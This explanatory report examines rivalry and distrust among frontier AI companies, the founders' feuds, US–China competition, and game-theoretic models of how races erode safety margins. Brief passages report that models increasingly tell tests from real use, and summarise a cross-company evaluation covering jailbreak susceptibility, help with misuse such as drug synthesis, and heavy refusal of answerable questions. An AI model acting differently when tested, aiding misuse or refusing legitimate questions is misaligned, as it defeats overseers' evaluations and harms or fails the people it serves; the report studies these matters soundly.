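# Rivalry and distrust among AI companies, and what they do to safety in the US–China race

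## What are the company race and the national race?

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, build the most capable general AI models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The company race is the competition among these companies, within one country or across borders, to have the most capable models first. The national race is the competition between the United States and China for leadership in AI. The two races overlap because a country's standing in AI depends largely on what its companies can build.

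A common fear about any such race is that developers in a hurry take less care. Having two races at once raises the narrower question of whether distrust among the companies makes each of them less careful than the race between the countries would by itself.

### The competitors and the prizes

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. The Chinese field is more crowded. Readers abroad have mostly heard of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, StepFun and others all maintain their own families of models. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul thinks these companies compete as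 fiercely with one another as with their foreign rivals, so China has its own company race.

American AI companies also compete with Chinese ones. By August 2026, Chinese progress was pushing American prices down, Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. OpenAI was cutting the price of one model by 80 per cent and another by 20 per cent, and Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise.

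The companies want revenue, investment and staff, and each of these helps to win the others. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. It then raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Months before the listing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) said that whichever company listed first would get earlier access to chips, data centres and talent. Anthropic's core plan is to have its models help build better models. By the commentator Mowshowitz's reading, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

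In the national race, the two countries are competing for economic and military power. Much American thinking rests on the belief, described in an essay in American Affairs, that the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) will gain a decisive advantage in both. American spending fits that belief. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026 alone, compared with roughly $53 billion over three years at Alibaba. Some Chinese companies talk about AGI too, but Chinese policymakers care more about making models efficient and getting them into use, so the two countries may not be pursuing the same goal.

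American officials mostly talk as if the United States could win the race and address safety at the same time. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* quotes Senator Jim Banks on a "dual mandate" of winning the race while dealing with its security problems. It also reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that the two countries could agree on a safety protocol only because the United States was ahead, by about eight months on one government estimate.

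### What taking care costs

A company's safety margin is the time, money, testing and restraint it puts into preventing harm beyond what it needs to sell its product. For example, a bank will not buy a model that leaks its customers' records, so even a developer with no interest in safety would fix the leak, and that work does not count toward the margin.

Outsiders can observe parts of a company's safety effort. One is how long the company tests a model before release, although this is a rough measure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the same week of testing may now give less assurance than it once did. Another is how many staff and how much computing power go to safety work, where the company discloses this. A third is the company's release conditions, meaning the tests a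 model must pass or the safeguards it must have before customers get it. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated documents setting out such plans in 2025, most of them under no legal duty to do so. The last is the company's willingness to delay or abandon a model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) includes that willingness in its definition of responsible development. It is probably the hardest part to judge from outside, since outsiders don't see the delays that a company considered and rejected.

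A company can add to one part of its safety margin, such as audits, without adding to another, such as slower development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, commits six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia) to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not deal with the speed of development. Better audits may well lower the risk, but each signatory still gains as much as before by going faster.

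In most industries, a company's own interest comes fairly close to producing a large enough safety margin. Askell and colleagues attribute this to customers avoiding dangerous products, courts awarding damages and regulators imposing fines. They expect all three to work less well for AI. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A company also cannot pay for more damage than its assets cover, so it has less reason to guard against the worst outcomes. Anthropic made a similar point to investors in its prospectus, which Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It acknowledged that after a catastrophic incident, even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the losses.

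The link between competition and safety depends on an assumed safety–performance trade-off, in which effort or time spent on safety slows a developer's progress. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call safety "a tax on capability". Askell and colleagues' argument holds even if safety work speeds progress, as long as it adds less speed than the same money would add elsewhere. Their argument also requires being first to be worth something, and they admit that it sometimes is not. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some markets they come out ahead.

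If both conditions hold, competitors can enter a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety because the others do or might. Suppose two companies each plan three months of testing. One drops to two months and expects to release first. The other now expects to come second, so it does the same. Neither has gained on the other, both products have had less testing, and either company can cut again. Askell and colleagues think this could continue until winning is barely worth the effort. They also ask why this hasn't happened to drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the "bottom" in that industry to a level most people accept.

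### Two games that look alike

The analysis uses a table with two companies and two choices. The numbers below are illustrative. Company A's result comes first in each cell and Company B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B takes care | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by also taking care and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut corners and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice, is for both to cut corners.

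The game changes if a company that cuts safety alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers leave or because its managers believe that a rushed system could ruin them too. A's best reply to a careful rival is now to be careful, which earns it 3 rather than 2, but its best reply to a rival that cuts is still to cut. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side would take care if it were sure that the other would. It has two Nash equilibria, one with both careful and one with both cutting, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will take care with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from taking care and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from cutting, so taking care is better when *p* is above one half.

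Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires somebody to change the payoffs, for example through fines or liability, while in an assurance game it may be enough for each company to show convincingly what it is doing.

Roussel and colleagues modelled two states that each either race, at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the states are nearly level and fear a rival's victory more than losing control of the technology, racing is the only stable outcome. The prisoner's dilemma falls within this set of conditions. When the expected harm from losing control is high enough, the situation can become one of trust, where both would rather pause together than race together but neither wants to be the only one that pauses. Which game AI developers are in therefore depends partly on how dangerous they believe AI to be, and those beliefs can change.

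Companies also release models repeatedly, so if one cuts corners this year, its rivals may retaliate by doing the same next year. Askell and colleagues note that this threat can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma behave more like an assurance game. The effect would be weaker if a single advance could put one company so far ahead that its rivals could never catch up, because they could not then retaliate.

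The players may also see no dilemma at all. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. If they ignore the danger, both do better when both are unsafe, which game theorists call a deadlock. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. The safe pair does better once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent. An executive who puts the risk at 2 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 20 could therefore disagree about whether there is a problem to solve, even if they agree on everything else.

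Companies' statements about themselves don't show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A company in an assurance game would say this, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma that wanted to look responsible, since the offer to slow down commits it to nothing until somebody accepts.

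### What distrust means here

People use the word distrust for several attitudes, and these enter the table in different places.

A company may think that a rival would use powerful AI badly, which makes losing to that rival worse. In the assurance game above, if A dreads what B would do with the technology, it might rate being careful and losing at −3 instead of 0. A would then need to be more than 80 per cent sure that B will take care before taking care itself, up from 50 per cent. In race models, this attitude is called enmity. Openness does little to reduce it, because A may believe what B says about its plans and still dislike them.

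A company may not know how far along its rival is. It then has to guess how much testing it can do without falling behind, and a nervous company will guess low, which reduces safety. Formal models give some reason to doubt that more information always helps, since a company that learns its rival is close behind may hurry more.

The remaining attitude is disbelief that a rival will keep a promise. Askell and colleagues use "trust" in this sense, as the value of *p*. A's best choice depends on *p* in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where A does better by cutting corners even when it is certain that B will take care. When one company loses confidence in the other, it also gives the other a reason to lose confidence. These doubts can arise without any lying, because an agreement to develop AI "responsibly" is vague enough for companies to disagree about whether somebody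 has broken it.

### The main answers

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that rivalry among companies erodes safety, because competitive pressure may push the labs into a race to the bottom even if none of them intends it. Others hold that rivalry improves safety, since companies that need customers, staff and public approval will copy one another's better practices in a race to the top. A third camp believes the contest with China outweighs both effects. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A fourth view is that the contest with China is mostly an excuse for the company race. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* does not go that far, but it argues that talk of competition plays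 an outsized part in American thinking about AI and, separately, that the industry's leaders "don't want to be governed".

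## Why do the leading AI companies distrust one another?

The people who run the leading American AI companies have known one another for about a decade, and several used to work together. Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and Altman now runs it. Dario Amodei worked there for four years, then left to start Anthropic. Musk now has a competing company, xAI, which has merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, the laboratory that OpenAI's founders set out to beat. Many of their private opinions of one another became public when Musk sued OpenAI and the founders' emails came out in court.

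### A counterweight to Google

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, because he thought its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world".

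This is distrust of motives, which race models call enmity. The founders believed that it mattered enormously who won and that Google was the wrong winner. In the published emails, they mostly take their view of Hassabis for granted and give very little evidence for it.

They also had to guess how far along DeepMind was. Musk thought the chance of DeepMind building a general AI would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and he told his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. He therefore concluded that OpenAI needed more urgency and a significant result within six to nine months.

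OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for staff before OpenAI had announced itself. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at the new company huge counteroffers the next day. OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 and asked each for a personal promise to ignore other offers.

Musk brought China into the founders' correspondence in July 2017, when he shared a news article about Beijing's AI plans and commented that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project. The founders had by then been racing Google for a year and a half, so in this case the company race came first, and the national race gave them another reason to speed up.

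### Musk's break with OpenAI

In 2017, OpenAI's founders came to believe that they could not keep up with Google by relying on donations, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half of the equity and initial control of the board, though he expected his control to shrink quickly as the board grew.

In September, Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman a list of their doubts. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one. They therefore thought it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They also doubted Altman, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.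 Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay.

Sutskever and Brockman may have believed that Musk meant his promises when he made them, but they doubted that he would keep them once OpenAI was close to AGI. No contract they discussed seemed strong enough to reassure them.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, after telling his colleagues that OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure" against Google. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. When Musk heard in October 2022 that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he texted Altman that it was "a bait and switch". Altman answered that OpenAI had offered Musk equity and had seen no other way to raise enough capital.

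The emails contain evidence for both sides of the lawsuit that followed. In September 2017, after Musk threatened to withdraw his money, Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and Brockman and Sutskever said that they wanted to keep it. That supports Musk's account of a broken promise. But Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit in November 2015, before the launch, and in late 2018 he warned that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year "immediately or forget it". OpenAI published some of these messages in its defence. It also said that Musk had donated less than $45 million and others more than $90 million (Fortune, 2024).

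The case reached a federal jury in California in spring 2026. The nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict on 18 May. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Unless an appeal succeeds, no court will have decided whether OpenAI broke its word. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge thought he might struggle there, Fortune (2026) reported, because when the time limit expired is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

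OpenAI's explanation of Musk's lawsuit shows distrust of his motives. Its lawyers told the jury that Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, was using the courts to slow a rival. Musk denied this, but according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the timing of his filings did little to help him.

### The departure that produced Anthropic

OpenAI addressed the danger of a race in its 2018 charter. It committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Amodei, then a senior researcher, came to distrust his superiors on several points, including this commitment.

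The journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for his book *The AGI Chronicles*, described the split between OpenAI and Anthropic in The Atlantic in September 2026. The Chinese summary by 龙, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, traces the split to a 2017 fundraising idea called the "Countries Plan". Five people familiar with the plan said Brockman and Sutskever considered auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI to governments, including those of the United States and other major powers, reasoning that governments would eventually take the technology anyway. Amodei objected by email that the plan would intensify an arms race and could lead to human rights atrocities. OpenAI says it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country.

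Two later disputes were about whether Altman was telling Amodei the truth. While OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei wanted to ensure that Microsoft could not veto a future takeover of OpenAI, since a takeover was the most likely way to carry out the stop-and-assist clause. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree, but Amodei doubted this. During the private trial of GPT-3, an early language model, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers. He later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

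Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020. According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), they had already been discussing money, computing power and which researchers to take with them, and they called their exit talks "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many staff the leavers could take, how long each side should refrain from poaching, who could keep internal research and whether they could criticise each other in public. Their need to negotiate public criticism suggests that they did not trust each other.

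Besides the grievances over safety, the Wall Street Journal's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* mentions "personal wounds". According to The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, Amodei tried to limit Brockman's influence over the language models and felt left out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama.

OpenAI's leadership split again in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, a director, voted for the dismissal. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for a new board and attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. On that account, the directors doubted what Altman told them, much as Amodei had. Sutskever left the following year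 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to keep its work free of short-term commercial pressure.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

As the companies grew, they had more to hide from each other, and they reacted to what they thought a rival might be about to do. OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out in late 2022 because it had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot, four people told Reuters for *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). The launch came two weeks after Altman gave the order. According to the same report, executives at both companies pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans over their 2026 share listings, and some banks put up internal barriers between the teams advising each company.

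Hiring adds to the distrust because researchers who change companies take knowledge with them. In 2025 Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers, and Altman said publicly that it had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of obtaining trade secrets through former xAI employees. In June 2026 a judge found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal them, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge did not let xAI revise its complaint a second time. xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), while OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees.

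*OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets that same month. OpenAI then made a nearly identical accusation in return, telling the court that a former employee had given Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Such suspicions about hidden progress are hard to settle because, to clear itself completely, a company would have to open its research to the accuser.

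The public quarrels are mostly about motives. In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and Altman mockingly offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of that. According to the Wall Street Journal, Amodei has privately compared the legal battle between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. He also called a $25 million donation by Brockman to a pro-Trump political committee "evil". In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. That month it also ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking advertising in chatbots, which OpenAI had decided to introduce. Altman called Anthropic's advertisements dishonest. At a summit in India a few days later, the prime minister asked the AI executives on stage to join hands for a photograph, but Altman and Amodei only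 touched elbows.

Hassabis has quarrelled less in public. His sharpest exchange with OpenAI was about when to announce results from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that its model had reached gold-medal standard. Hassabis said DeepMind had held back its own result because the organisers had asked the labs to wait for independent checks. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had waited until the closing ceremony, as an organiser had asked. Both sides may have been sincere, which suggests that even a small, friendly arrangement can easily leave each side thinking the other cheated.

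### How distrust creates competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all have founders who had fallen out with, or feared, an existing developer. These founders started companies instead of campaigning for regulation or working on safety at a university. OpenAI's charter justifies this choice by arguing that advocacy alone would be insufficient and that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. Anyone who accepts this argument and distrusts the leader has a reason to build another frontier company.

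A new AI company needs a great deal of money, and raising it tends to make others suspicious. OpenAI could not raise enough from donations, so it turned to investors, which gave both Musk and Amodei grounds for complaint. A new company may even speed up the rival it fears. Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, warned Musk in 2018 that an underfunded OpenAI that published its research could be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale.

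Money and ambition may explain some of this apparent distrust. Money is a poor explanation for why the first researchers joined OpenAI. The company initially offered most of them $175,000, when Facebook was paying $800,000 a year to one researcher OpenAI hoped to recruit. The founders' motives are less clear. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in 2017 that the prospect of financial returns had driven their decisions in the negotiation. Musk's demand for control could equally have come from fear of Google or a wish to be in charge, and his preferred plan for rescuing OpenAI in 2018 was to attach it to Tesla. The quarrels over recognition and control of projects suggest that ambition also played some part in Anthropic's founding.

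The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both lead to the same action. Someone who believes that he can be trusted with AGI and his rivals can't has a moral reason to do what an ambitious person would want to do anyway. The stop-and-assist clause may not settle the question. A founder who cared only about safety would be willing to use it, but OpenAI itself would have to judge whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and a company that distrusts its rivals' motives may never find one that qualifies.

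Distrust can also benefit a company commercially. Anthropic internally calls its brand strategy the "healthy alternative", and that strategy works better if customers think badly of its competitors.

AI companies would still be racing without these feuds, because Meta, Amazon and the large Chinese technology companies had ordinary business reasons to build their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading American companies, were each founded in reaction to a developer their founders didn't trust, so the feuds probably increased the number of leading companies in the US.

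### What the rivals have shared

These companies do cooperate. Cheng (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that several of their leaders agreed in September 2026 that AI development should slow down. But their old suspicions extend to joint bodies too. In 2018 Brockman described the Partnership on AI, an industry group, as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

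The main standing body for cooperation among the companies is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up in 2023 to support safety research and agree on good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They give up fairly little by sharing this information, since a trick that gets dangerous instructions out of one company's chatbot may well work on the others. The agreement does not oblige members to reveal their training methods or release plans, so it does little to ease fears of hidden progress.

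In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings on 27 August.

The results of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's models were unflattering enough to be credible. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in tests for made-up facts, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but got more wrong. The Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best reasoning models at keeping instructions secret, but did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI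 publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more likely to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for drug synthesis. OpenAI also credited Anthropic with testing situations that OpenAI's own researchers had not concentrated on, such as whistleblowing.

Both companies limited the exercise to models they had already released. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic's tests did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August, before the results came out. OpenAI ran all its tests on Claude through Anthropic's public interface, so apart from the relaxed safeguards it had roughly the same access as a paying customer. OpenAI warned that neither company knew the other's models well enough for a fair comparison. The tests could therefore correct a false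 belief about how a rival's current products behave, but neither company could learn from them what the other was training or whether it would keep a promise. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use. Both companies said the withdrawal was unrelated to the tests.

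## What do models of AI races say about distrust and safety?

Distrust among the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic made them more inclined to think badly of one another, and it probably increased the number of leading companies. It is hard to learn from history how either change affects safety, because so much else changed at the same time. In a mathematical model, researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant, but the result depends on their assumptions.

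Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

### A race between equals

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety means a lower score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, which ends the race. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works, so a winner that chose a safety of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

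Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is 10, the most capable team will usually win even if the others drop all their precautions, while if *μ* is 0.1, almost any team can win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the others.

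In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this version, all *n* teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, however many teams there are. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. Its expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. The teams settle where the gain and the cost are equal:

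*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, and so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

When *μ* and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk is zero, while five teams still run a risk of 60 per cent.

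Extra teams make the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. Each team therefore loses less by cutting safety but still gains as much.

Distrust can therefore raise the risk in two ways, by making existing companies more hostile to each other and by adding new competitors. Two companies with *μ* = 1 and an enmity of 0.5 both take full care, so the risk is zero. If they fall out and enmity rises to 1, the risk rises to 50 per cent. If the quarrel also leads some of their staff to found an equally hostile third company, the risk reaches 67 per cent.

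### What counts as enmity

Enmity, or *e*, includes anything that makes a rival's success worth less to a company than its own, not just hatred. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes it as the opportunity cost of losing. A chief executive who liked his competitors would still have a high *e* if he expected the winner to take the whole market. The formula therefore does not distinguish distrust of a rival's motives from an ordinary wish to make money, and both reduce safety in the same way.

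How bad a team thinks a disaster would be also affects *e*, because the scale runs from disaster at 0 to the team's own success at 1. Suppose an executive values her company's success at 10, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −90. A rival's success is 90 per cent of the way up the scale, so her enmity is only 0.1. With *μ* = 1, even five companies run by people like her would take every precaution.

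A company with high enmity must thus think either that a disaster would not be much worse than losing, or that a rival's victory would itself be close to a disaster. OpenAI's founders seem to have taken the second view of a DeepMind victory, because they feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". For people with such fears, believing that AI is extremely dangerous may not make racing much less attractive.

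Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging teams into joint projects. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," they write. That follows from their formula, but the formula leaves out mistaken distrust. It describes a Nash equilibrium, in which every team correctly predicts how careful the others will be, while a real company might wrongly believe that its rival is careless.

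Armstrong and colleagues do not work through this case, but their rules are enough to solve it. Two teams with *μ* = 1 and no enmity should both choose complete safety. But if one becomes convinced that the other will choose a safety level of 0.5, its own best choice falls to about 0.83. It accepts a 17 per cent risk of causing a disaster itself because winning would keep a team it believes is more dangerous from getting there first. So a company with good motives can cut safety because it underestimates its rival's precautions. In this example the other team does not cut safety in turn, since its best reply to 0.83 is still complete safety.

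### When knowing more makes teams less careful

Companies often don't know how far along their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found that learning this can intensify the race between them.

Suppose first that each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. A capable team expects to win, so it has a lot to lose by cutting safety. A weak team has little to lose, because it will win only if all the others are weaker still. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with an enmity of 1, safety is half of capability. If *μ* is 2, the more capable team has an average capability of 4/3 and so an average safety of 2/3, which leaves a disaster risk of 1/3.

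Now suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can expect to get just under *s* − Δ by overtaking it and (1 − *e*)*s* by letting it win. The leader can add precautions until these two amounts are equal, because beyond that point the runner-up would prefer to cut corners and win. Setting *s* − Δ equal to (1 − *e*)*s* gives

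*s* = Δ/*e*

again with a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1 can afford a safety of only 0.3. If the rival's enmity were 0.5, the leader could afford 0.6. The *e* in this formula belongs to the runner-up, so how careful the leader can be depends on how much its closest rival minds losing to it. A leading company that wants more time for safety therefore has a selfish reason to make its rivals less afraid of it.

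The formulas give the following disaster risks for two teams.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the middle row, the risk is zero when the two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. It rises to 1/3 when each team knows its own capability, and to 5/12 when each also knows the other's. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from people knowing something.

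The reason is that the dangerous situations depend on what teams know. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When they know every team's capability, a reckless winner is likely whenever the top two are close. Both situations become rarer as *μ* grows, but close races become rarer more slowly. With two teams and a large *μ*, doubling *μ* cuts the risk to a quarter if capabilities are private but only to about half if they are public.

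The bottom row shows that the harm depends on enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, teams that know only their own capability run a higher risk than teams that know everything. Armstrong and colleagues noticed this too. They recommended more sharing where capability matters little and enmity is low, and more secrecy where capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They also warned that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

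### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one of the model's strongest assumptions. In the original version, a team whose score is higher by one part in a million wins for certain. Research involves more luck than that, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let a team's chance of winning rise smoothly with its score. With two teams whose scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

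exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *m* is decisiveness. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 62 per cent of the time when *m* is 5 and 99 per cent of the time when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Higher decisiveness usually means more danger, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a team's chances of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities makes the race safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *μ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When *m* is about 6, a team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 per cent of the time.

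The change comes mostly from close races. If the smallest cut in safety decides the winner, two teams that know they are level will cut it hard. When luck matters more, the same cut only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, so both quickly become more careful. Secret races are dangerous because weak teams gamble, and a little more luck changes their behavior less. In this model too, teams that know only their own capability are never safer than teams that know nothing.

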